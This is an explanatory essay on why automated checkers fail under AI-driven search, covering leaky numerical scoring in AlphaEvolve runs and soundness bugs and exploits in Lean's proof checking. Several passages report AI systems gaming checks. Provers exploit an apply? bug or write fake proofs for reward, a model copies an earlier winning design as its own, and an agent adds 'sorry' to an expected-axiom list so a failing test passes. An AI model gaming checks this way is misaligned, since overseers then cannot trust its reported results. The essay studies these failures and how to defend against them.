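The choice also doesn't have to be made for every submission. HorizonMath's two filters left four new closed forms, few enough for experts to examine by hand. Checking I₀ by hand took about a page of calculus.

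## What happens when a search is driven by the checker's score?

On HorizonMath, each model normally made one attempt per problem, and the checker's verdict had no effect on later answers. Many discovery systems instead generate thousands or millions of candidates, keep those that score well and build new candidates from them. Generating so many candidates and building on the high-scoring ones both make false positives more common.

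A search can produce so many wrong candidates that even a checker that rarely errs accepts mostly wrong answers. Suppose one candidate in a million is right, and the checker accepts every right candidate but also one wrong candidate in 10,000. Out of a million candidates, it will accept the right one and about 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 1 percent chance of being right. This happens because the checker's error rate, though low, is 100 times the share of candidates that are right. To keep wrong answers below 1 percent of those accepted, the checker could accept at most about one wrong candidate in 100 million.

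A second check helps only if it rejects some of the wrong candidates that the first accepts. If it also accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first check, the expected number of false answers falls from 100 to about 0.01. If both checks have the same flaw, all 100 remain.

### Why feedback raises the error rate

Feedback from the checker raises the share of wrong proposals that pass above one in 10,000. Suppose a small change to an accepted wrong answer passes half the time, because the changed answer exploits the same flaw in the checker. If the search keeps accepted answers and modifies them, most of its proposals will soon be variants of that wrong answer, and the share of wrong proposals that pass will climb towards 50 percent.

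In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly this kind of retention shifts a search for programs that steer a spacecraft to a docking target. Each design came with a certificate, a mathematical function meant to prove that the craft arrives and obeys a speed limit. When the search reserved half its places for designs with valid certificates, 515 of 10,120 new proposals passed the exact check, compared with none without that rule. Their checker was accurate, but a flawed one would multiply flawed designs in the same way.

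Numerical scores have a related problem, because a search maximizes the sum of a candidate's true value and the scoring program's error. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 1,000 candidates will then score about 0.03 too high, and the best of a million about 0.05 too high. These errors are small, but if the program overrates one candidate in a million by 1, a search of several million will probably find such a candidate and rank it first.

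Training a language model on a checker's verdicts applies the same pressure to the model itself. Suppose a developer uses the earlier checker, which accepts 100 wrong answers for each right one, and trains a model to imitate those of its own answers that were accepted. If the training works perfectly, every answer the new model gives will pass, and about 99 percent will be wrong. The share of right answers will still have risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Further rounds won't raise it, because the checker rewards exploits as much as right answers.

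### Conditions tested only at sample points

In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites short programs, a scoring program runs and scores each one, and the better programs become the starting point for the next rewrites. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several.

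In the mode they used most, each evolved program searches for the best object it can find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives that object's score. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates, each another chance to hit a flaw in the scoring.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. One cause was a scoring program that used unreliable answers from a cheap language model. Another was that the program tested a condition, such as positivity, only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

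A small example shows how the second kind of leak works. The task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative, equals 1 at x = 0, and has the smallest possible integral. The integral can be very close to 0 but never below it. Now suppose the scoring program tests for negative values only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. It will accept

f(x) = 1 − K sin²(10πx)

for every K, because the sine is zero at all eleven points. The integral of f is 1 − K/2. Up to K = 1 the function is valid and the integral is at least ½. Above K = 1 the function dips below zero between the test points, but the score keeps improving at the same rate. At K = 100 the integral is −49, which is impossible for a function that is never negative.

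A random function would rarely oscillate in step with the test points, but a search can produce a function that does by increasing K. The score doesn't indicate when f becomes invalid.

Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points would catch this function, but 1 − K sin²(1000πx) would pass that test. Random test points are harder to anticipate, but 100 of them miss a dip of width 0.001 about 90 percent of the time.

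The checker can prevent this error by using a limit on the slope of f. Every x is within 0.05 of one of the eleven test points, so if the slope never exceeds L in size and f is at least 0.05L at every test point, f cannot be negative anywhere. For K = 100, the steepest slope is about 3,142, so f would have to be at least 157 at every test point. Its value there is only 1, so the checker rejects it. This test also rejects valid functions that come close to zero.

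### Impossible scores

Such a leak ruined the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. For a function f, the overlap at distance t is the integral of f multiplied by a copy of itself shifted by t. The problem is to make the smallest overlap for t between 0 and 1 as large as possible relative to the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

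AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. In every run, the system eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical integration and "got impossibly high scores". The scoring program also tried thousands of simple transformations of each proposal, so each irregular function had many more chances to benefit from these errors.

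Numerical integration can give wrong results for irregular functions because it evaluates them only at selected points. A spike of height 100 and width 0.0001 has an area of 0.01. If the points are 0.01 apart, a simple method counts that area as 1 when a point lands on the spike and as 0 when none does.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. This would remove the approximation. The integral of a step function is a finite sum. The overlap of two copies changes linearly as t moves from one multiple of the step width to the next, so if the width divides 1 evenly, the smallest overlap occurs at one of those multiples, and a program can compute the overlap at every one.

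The restriction doesn't necessarily make the results worse. In a related problem, a step function with 50,000 parts raised the best known lower bound from 0.901564 to 0.961.

### A fast score and a slow one

Another of the 67 problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Both must be negative at zero, and the aim is for both to become and stay non-negative as close to zero as possible. The scoring program had to find the last place where a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast version with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable version with exact fractions.

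Their table gives an upper bound for each number of adjustable double roots, which are points where the function touches zero without crossing it. The bound improves slowly from 0.32831 with six roots to 0.32784 with ten, then drops to 0.324228 with eleven and 0.321591 with twelve. Seven of the roots in the eleven-root entry are round numbers such as 30 and 35, although optimized roots are rarely round.

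For the same problem, Roeling (2026), in *NeuralCert*, used exact arithmetic to certify a bound that corresponds to 0.32786, the same as the table's entry for nine roots. The last two entries may still be right, since other mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102 from a different kind of function. But the sudden improvement is a good reason to recheck them with exact arithmetic.

Rounding had also misled Roeling's search on this problem. Apparent improvements kept leading it to systems of equations that could magnify a small error by a factor of 10¹⁷ or more. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so no digit of the result was reliable, and recomputing at higher precision eliminated those candidates. The final certificate uses a polynomial with rational coefficients and Sturm's method, which counts its real roots exactly. This proves that the polynomial is never negative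 anywhere in the required range, instead of checking it only at sample points.

### Closing loopholes between runs

A scoring program can also count two different objects as the same. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on the graph reconstruction conjecture. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. Deleting one point and its lines gives a smaller graph called a card. The conjecture is that any graph with at least three points is determined by its full collection of unlabelled cards, one for each point.

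Bérczi asked for programs that rebuild a graph from its cards. If the cards kept the original numbering of the points, a program could exploit that, so Bérczi renumbered every card at random. The scoring program tested each collection under five renumberings and counted only the worst result.

Early versions for planar graphs, which can be drawn without lines crossing, compared cards by a quick fingerprint based on how each point's neighbours are connected. Such fingerprints cannot distinguish a hexagon from two separate triangles, because every point in both has exactly two neighbours. A search could therefore learn to produce wrong graphs that have the right fingerprints. Bérczi switched to an exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs.

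The final programs got perfect scores on 1,420 bipartite graphs and, in a separate experiment, on 896 planar graphs. These scores do not prove the conjecture even for the tested graphs, because a perfect score requires only that the rebuilt graph have the right cards. If two different graphs had the same cards, a program could return the wrong one and still score perfectly. Bérczi presents the results as a source of new conjectures.

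Making the score stricter can also leave the search without guidance, because when almost every candidate scores zero, the scores don't show which ones are closer to a solution. Bérczi therefore gave partial credit for matching the number of lines and the number at each point, but kept that credit small enough that matching the cards always mattered more.

A program can also score well but fail on cases the checker doesn't test. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. For an n × n grid where n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 for n = 2025. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. The program it found produced optimal tilings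 for those sizes, but not for every n.

### Exact arithmetic as a repair

The usual fix for rounding errors is to search with fast, approximate arithmetic and then check the best result exactly. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* to bound ω, one of the best-known constants in computer science. The time needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows roughly like n^ω, but the value of ω is unknown. The school method shows that ω is at most 3. The best previous upper bound was 2.371339, and they lowered it to 2.371177.

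Their method adjusts about seven million numbers, and an existing theorem turns any values that satisfy certain inequalities into a bound on ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that adjusts the numbers, and its score was the resulting bound. AlphaEvolve's changes improved the bound by only about 0.000065, so a small violation of the inequalities could have produced the same apparent improvement.

To rule this out, Dupont and colleagues rounded the final numbers to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. Logarithms are generally not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction known to be too large or too small. For example, 7⁵ = 16,807 is greater than 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so log₂ 7 is greater than 14/5, and 7⁶ = 117,649 is less than 2¹⁷ = 131,072, so log₂ 7 is less than 17/6. In the main inequality, the left side must be at least 8 log₂ 7, so they used an upper bound for that logarithm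 and lower bounds for everything on the left. One quantity on the left depends on a maximum that has no formula, so they replaced that maximum with a proven upper bound. These replacements can weaken the final result but cannot make it false.

An approximate object can also be enough if a theorem guarantees that an exact one exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The scoring program added up the overlaps between spheres and accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, because a separate argument shows that an arrangement that close to valid can be turned into an exact one.

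Rounding error in a logarithm calculation can make a guarantee false. For their docking designs, Jain and colleagues compute the number of steps after which the craft is guaranteed to be within tolerance. A bound on the distance shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, so the formula divides one logarithm by another and rounds up. In one case with a factor of 0.99996, ordinary computer arithmetic gave 10,000 steps when the exact answer was 10,001. This can happen when the true quotient is barely above 10,000 and the computer stores it as exactly 10,000, so rounding up changes nothing. None of their published results had this error, but they now check every step count exactly.

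Exact computation can settle only finite questions. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) reports a counterexample, found with help from language models, that answers a question open since 2012. AdaBoost combines many weak prediction rules by repeatedly changing the weights on its training examples, and the question was whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. In the counterexample, two small systems compete for updates and approach a common cycle at different rates. Each burst of updates multiplies one system's distance from the cycle by about 0.3074 and the other's by about 0.4515.

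The weights cannot repeat if the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is irrational, and computing more digits of the ratio could never prove that it is. The proof instead uses algebraic norms, which are products of conjugates. The norms of the two factors are 1/2 and 1. If the ratio were rational, some positive powers of the factors would be equal. Their norms would then be equal too, so a positive power of 1/2 would have to equal 1, which is impossible. The finite computations, including the first 140 updates, were verified with exact fractions. People needed more than a month after the models first produced the construction to verify the whole solution.

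### An exact check of the wrong input

Roeling's development notes show what can go wrong on both sides of an exact check. The main mathematical problem concerns a constant M_k, the largest value a certain ratio can take over functions of k variables. If M_k exceeds 8 for some k, then there are infinitely many groups of three primes in which all three lie within a fixed distance of one another. Any function gives a lower bound for M_k, so Roeling used a neural network to look for functions that give large bounds.

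Early versions of the search pursued values of 118, 979 and 520 million, although the true value is a small number. Roeling attributes this to the optimizer, which "maximises R_true + error(θ)", where R is the ratio and θ is the network's settings. M_k has a proven upper bound of k·log k/(k − 1), so the program began to reject anything above it.

That did not prevent a false value just below the ceiling. At k = 3600 the ceiling is about 8.191, and the search returned 8.1376. The value stayed the same on a finer grid, which is the standard test for numerical error, because the error did not come from the grid. The program had mixed up two scales for the same variable, which inflated the scores of very narrow functions. The search had put nearly all its weight on the function whose score was inflated most.

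Roeling found the mistake while trying to rebuild the function for exact certification. A simple ratio of integrals should have matched the stored value but differed from it by orders of magnitude. Later work with a different family of functions did certify a value above 8, at k = 3655, so the false result was more convincing because it was close to a true one.

Some of the protective checks rejected good candidates. In a variant of the problem, the true value at k = 50 can be at least 4.02, but the program still applied the original ceiling of 3.99 and stopped valid runs. At another point, one tolerance setting rejected every legitimate candidate.

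The exact stage had its own failures. At k = 500, rounding errors in an earlier step had reduced part of the data to noise. A program meant to remove unimportant components discarded 48 of them because removing them appeared to do no harm. The exact stage then certified a lower bound of about 10⁻¹² for what was left. Roeling calls this "valid but worthless". The inequality was true, but the function it applied to bore almost no resemblance to the one the search had found.

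A later run took 11 hours and certified 0.000089, although the approximate value was about 4.19. The program had rounded every coefficient to the same number of binary places, equivalent to about 14 decimal places, which turned some very small coefficients into zero. Such coefficients can still matter, because 10⁻²⁰ times a component of size 10²⁰ contributes as much as 1 times a component of size 1. Roeling now keeps the leading digits of every coefficient, however small, and compares the rounded function with the original before starting the long computation.

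These failures wasted time but did not produce a false theorem. Each certificate gave a lower bound that a specific function achieves, so bad input could only make the bound weaker.

### Valid answers to an imperfect score

A search can also exploit a difference between the score and the real goal, even when every calculation is exact. In one set of experiments, Jain and colleagues let language models run the whole search, with a simplified version of the docking time as the score. Two of the final designs scored 8,594, but one guaranteed docking within 59 steps and the other only within 2,896. Across the 14 main runs that used this score, the score had almost no correlation with the guaranteed time.

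The model of the spacecraft was also simplified. In a second task, a craft chases a target that tries to escape, and the score is the distance from the target within which the chaser is guaranteed to end up. The checker divided time into one-second steps and ignored how far the thrust moves the craft during each step. When Jain and colleagues included that movement, all 12 designs they rechecked still had valid guarantees, but the guaranteed distances grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six best designs and only 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six.

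This is the pattern to expect if the search had favoured designs that benefit from the simplification. The increase overstates how much worse the designs themselves became, because part of it came from certificates fitted to the simplified model. In simulations, the chase distances of the six best designs grew by factors of 1.5 to 2.4.

In an early trial of the docking search, a language model could read the researchers' files. It found the winning design from an earlier run and returned it as its own, with all 24 numbers the same. The checker correctly accepted the design because it was valid. After the researchers hid the files, a search from the same starting point reached a score of 24,629 instead of 9,484 (lower is better). They excluded the run with the copied design, isolated all later runs from old results and began comparing new proposals with earlier winners, although that comparison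 can detect only exact copies.

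## Can a formal proof checker accept a false theorem?

Researchers usually write a scoring program for a single problem, so each new program brings new mistakes. A formal proof checker instead applies the same rules of logic to every theorem, and many people have a stake in finding its errors. A bug in the checker can still let it accept a false theorem, and AI systems helped find several such bugs in Lean in 2026. Most of the false proofs AI systems have submitted are cruder and exploit the software around the checker.

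### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof usually starts as a list of commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "use induction". Tactics are small programs that build a proof term, a single expression that records every step of the argument. The kernel then checks that term.

For example, the proof term for "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel works out what the function returns, checks that this matches the statement, and accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic failed to swap the two, the kernel would find a proof of P where it needed a proof of Q and reject the proof. A tactic can therefore contain mistakes, or come from an untrusted AI system, without making the result unreliable.

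This works because Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that Bertrand Russell proposed type theory to rule out paradoxes such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In type theory, writing down such a set is a syntax error. Hales also cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory related to Lean's and back, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

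A proof may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another makes related objects equal in a construction that groups them, and the third picks an element from any collection that is not empty. Anyone can declare more axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. The placeholder "sorry", which stands in for the missing parts of an unfinished proof, also counts as an axiom. A reader can check that a theorem uses only the standard three with a Lean command that lists the axioms behind it.

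A digit match gives a much weaker guarantee. The claim that the cosine integral equals π/8 covers every decimal place, and agreement to 42 places leaves infinitely many untested. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that no finite list of passed tests can settle a claim about infinitely many cases, whereas a proof can, because it is finite and can be checked in a finite number of steps. A kernel without bugs would also reject every wrong proof, however many candidates a search produced.

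A kernel with a bug can fail much more badly than a numerical check, which the false formulas for π could pass only by being close to π. Lean has a statement called False, which nobody should be able to prove, and every other statement logically follows from it. A flaw that lets someone prove False, known as a soundness bug, therefore lets them prove any conjecture and its negation.

Few people will ever read the longest formal proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Its AI system wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean,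 the blogger's computer ran out of memory while checking the proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Success messages without a proof

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let this tactic report success when the kernel had not checked a theorem in the usual way. Lean filled the gap with the placeholder "sorry", and a second error in the same proof suppressed the usual warning. A program that only looked for error messages or warnings would count the result as a proof.

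At least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. One was for miniF2F, a collection of competition-level math problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which draws on a university contest. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model's developers reported the exploit themselves.

Training can make such tricks common. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for accepted proofs and learned to write fake ones that passed the existing tests. Its developers wrote a program that breaks each proof into its grammatical parts and looks for forbidden ones. They then resumed training from the 80th step with this stricter test. On 1,024 training problems, the retrained model produced fewer fake proofs and a higher share of valid ones.

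Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect any model trained this way to "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". They recommend Comparator, a checking program from the organization that develops Lean, but say it would not address the `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic, because Comparator looks for the finished theorem and reruns its proof through the kernel, so it should reject a success message with no proof behind it.

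### Trusting the compiler

The kernel is slow at large calculations because it works through them one logical step at a time. A tactic called native_decide avoids this by translating the calculation into machine code, running the code and accepting the answer. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler being correct. The compiler is a far larger program than the kernel, and Lean records this dependence as an extra axiom.

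People use native_decide for good reasons. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) uses it for many exact integer and polynomial checks. The final theorem's axiom list contains the three standard axioms and 1,215 others generated by these checks. The paper states that the result depends on the compiler as well as the kernel.

But if the compiled code and the logical definition ever disagree, the result is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used such a disagreement to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for a piece at an absurdly distant position, the function should by definition return an empty string,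 but the compiled version returned the whole original string. One part of the proof showed that the result was empty, and native_decide, which relies on the compiled version, showed that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor fixed the remaining disagreement five days after the report. The kernel had worked correctly, and the axiom list for the false theorem showed the extra axiom.

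Lean also lets a programmer give the compiler different code to run in place of a definition. The substitute can run faster, but nothing forces it to agree with the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that such substitutions have also produced proofs of False, and they advise anyone testing AI provers to forbid native_decide or restrict it carefully.

### Forged and edited axiom reports

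Reading the axiom list catches native_decide and "sorry", as long as the list is genuine. Lean code can run programs during compilation, so a submission could print a fake axiom report that shows no problems into the build log, where compilation messages are recorded. An audit that examines the theorem's dependencies directly is safer than one that reads the log. Jain and colleagues put the Lean proofs of their spacecraft designs through a separate audit, which rejects any that rest on unfinished steps or unapproved axioms.

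*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project that proves properties of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that Lean's own command for listing axioms can also miss axioms that a proof reaches through certain imported definitions. The project uses a script that traces every declaration back to its axioms. The project then runs the compiled library through the kernel a second time, in a separate process. This second run can reveal a skipped check, but it uses the same kernel and would repeat any bug in it.

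An AI agent that can edit the audit may change what counts as a pass. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes one case from a project on a theorem in quantum computing. The project listed the axioms it expected each main result to depend on, and an automatic test failed if the actual axioms differed. An agent assigned to repair a failing test added "sorry" to the expected list. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and it never reached the main version. The project's records show no other case of this kind.

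### Bugs in the kernel

In all of these failures, the kernel itself worked correctly. Soundness bugs in the kernel are less common, but *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to write a Lean checker in Lean and prove it correct, found one. AI systems have since made such bugs much easier to find, and Lean's developers fixed several between July and September 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first Lean bug of the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug made it possible to prove any theorem, including a false one, but only if a hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a false proof accepted in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, which runs the kernel separately.

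The second bug did affect Comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The Lean code contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False, which showed that the disproof had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture.

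*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the cause. In Lean, people define new types by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for example, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To handle a type nested inside a list like this, the kernel generates a helper type. If the original type had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter dropped out of the helper type and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that parameter could lead to a proof of False.

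Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter. A program had to skip that stage and send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting programs that can do this. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls that misguided, since an attacker could also skip the earlier stage by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

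Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False in Lean. They are described in the release notes for version 4.34.0, which came out on 14 September (Lean, 2026).

One flaw was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never treats unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them, so it sometimes accepted A and C as equal only if it had already checked the other two pairs. A carefully built definition could therefore pass an equality test at one stage and fail it at another. This gave the definition an induction rule that did not match the rule's own type, which led to a contradiction.

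The second concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If someone could hide the number 0 in one proof and 1 in another proof of the same statement, then read the numbers back, it would follow that 0 = 1, so the kernel must prevent this. Its safeguard applied only to expressions it identified as statements. When the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a statement, it treated the expression as not being one, and so skipped the safeguard, instead of rejecting the expression.

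The third was in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts how many times the program refers to each object, so it can reuse an object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make the kernel read memory that no longer held the right object.

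The same release stopped accepting old versions of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large whole numbers. Even a small kernel depends on the software it runs on, and bugs in those versions could make Lean produce false results in rare cases.

All three of Selsam's exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so these bugs are unlikely to make a checker accept an honest mathematician's mistake. They matter when the proof comes from a person or AI system with an incentive to get it accepted.

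### Is a second kernel enough?

De Moura had argued in March 2026 that independent kernels would catch bugs of this kind. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data, so anyone can write another program to check it. The main alternative kernel was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. A bug in one kernel would then matter only if the other had it too.

Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both the official kernel and nanoda. In the postmortem, de Moura says this took two unrelated bugs. The week-old version of nanoda that accepted the disproof checked the parameter that the official kernel missed, but it mishandled expressions that extract one part of a larger object. In Kumar's proof, the one spot that the official kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the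 nanoda flaw, and the current version contained a fix.

De Moura replies that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as people keep both kernels up to date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The reply is fair, but the July case weakens the original argument more than de Moura acknowledges. If two checkers make unrelated random errors, few wrong answers will get past both. But an attacker can look for a flaw in each kernel and build a single proof that exploits both, so a second kernel roughly doubles the work instead of making success a million times less likely. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same parameter bug as the official one because Mario Carneiro had copied that part of the official design.

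One of the later bugs also fooled nanoda. Selsam had found a batch of other mistakes in the official kernel by 1 August, and nanoda caught all of them. Of the three problems fixed in September, nanoda rejected the exploits based on stored equalities, and the memory counter bug did not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime. But it accepted the false proof that confused statements with data. A single flaw had fooled two separately written kernels, which de Moura had treated as unlikely in his March argument. The developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected that proof.

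Checking a proof with more kernels should help if the kernels are really different. Lean's developers keep a public collection of test cases called the Kernel Arena. One of these, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, contains an exploit of the equality bug. Of the 18 programs listed there, 12 reject the exploit and 4 accept it. Those 4 include an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file.

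### How OEIS Open checks its proofs

Anyone who lets AI systems submit proofs for credit has to assume that some will cheat. Adamczewski built OEIS Open, a benchmark of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, with this in mind. A model scores by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Each attempt runs across three isolated computing environments, called containers, without network access.

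1. The model works in the first container, where it can run any command. It could tamper with Lean itself there, but only the text of its proof leaves the container.
2. The second container has a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof. Hostile code in the proof can run at this stage, but it cannot reach the program that gives the verdict.
3. The third container receives the compiled file and runs SafeVerify, a checker that compares it with a trusted copy of the conjecture.

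SafeVerify runs every declaration in the submission through a fresh kernel. It requires the theorem to have the same name and exactly the same statement as the trusted copy. The definitions have to match too, so a model cannot make the conjecture easier by redefining one of its terms. SafeVerify allows only the three standard axioms, which excludes "sorry", native_decide and any axiom the model has added.

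With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 (30 percent) under these rules. GPT-5.5 settled 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind, had earlier settled 44 of the same conjectures. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 percent of a random sample of 100. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference to the models' scores on that sample.

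In January 2026, Hanson posted a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The proof passed the kernel a corrupted number that no valid Lean expression could produce, and the kernel's fast arithmetic then produced contradictory results about the number's size. Unlike the false proof from Trail of Bits, this one had a clean axiom list, containing only one of the three standard axioms.

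Hanson's proof did not fool Comparator. SafeVerify loads the compiled file straight into memory, including any corrupted objects. Comparator first writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the corrupted number into an ordinary one, so the proof failed. SafeVerify's developer released a fix for this case within six hours. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued in the same discussion that other attacks of this type were almost certainly possible and that the only consistent defence is never to load such files.

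Adamczewski later rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. Comparator rejected the previously accepted answers to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. These changes lowered the total from 147 to 144, or 29 percent.

This is good evidence that the model was not forging proofs on a large scale, since the only rejections came from defects in the benchmark's statements. It does not rule out a kernel bug, because both programs run the official kernel. But stored proofs can be rechecked with a newer kernel at any time, so a bug found later need not leave the results in doubt. Future versions of OEIS Open will use Comparator, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), another benchmark of open problems, already does.

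Not every published result goes through all of these tests. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. A month later Xena noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of them, though the blogger had no reason to expect failures. By then a sign error had forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. A kernel would almost certainly have caught such an error, because the next step would not have followed.

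### Kernels with proofs of their own

SafeVerify and Comparator cannot make the kernel itself correct, and testing cannot prove that it is. "This kernel never accepts a proof of False" is a claim about infinitely many possible inputs, so Kang and Kim's point about finite lists of tests applies here too, and only a proof about the kernel could establish the claim.

Such a proof now exists for one kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, ordinary set theory contains objects that behave as they describe. No object in set theory could be a proof of False, so con-leche never accepts one, as long as set theory is itself consistent. The proof covers programming mistakes like the one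 behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

Two weak points remain. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could have let a wrong proof through. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, because only input built to exploit them triggered the recent bugs. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where a fault like the overflowing memory counter could make a correct program give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof that relied on such faults would have to exploit them in two unrelated compilers or runtimes to pass both versions.

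Lean 4.35.0 has a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others, including both of these. The main obstacle to such checking is now the size of the proofs. One recent project contains more than 50 million lines of Lean, and some people propose libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels does not scale that far, so the largest AI-written proofs may be the hardest to check independently.

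### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must be written in Lean by an AI, claim a significant result and pass Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

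Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems. The one who expects a false proof to succeed argues that Lean is attractive for training models because it checks proofs automatically, and that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. A small exploit could also hide in 100 million lines of code.

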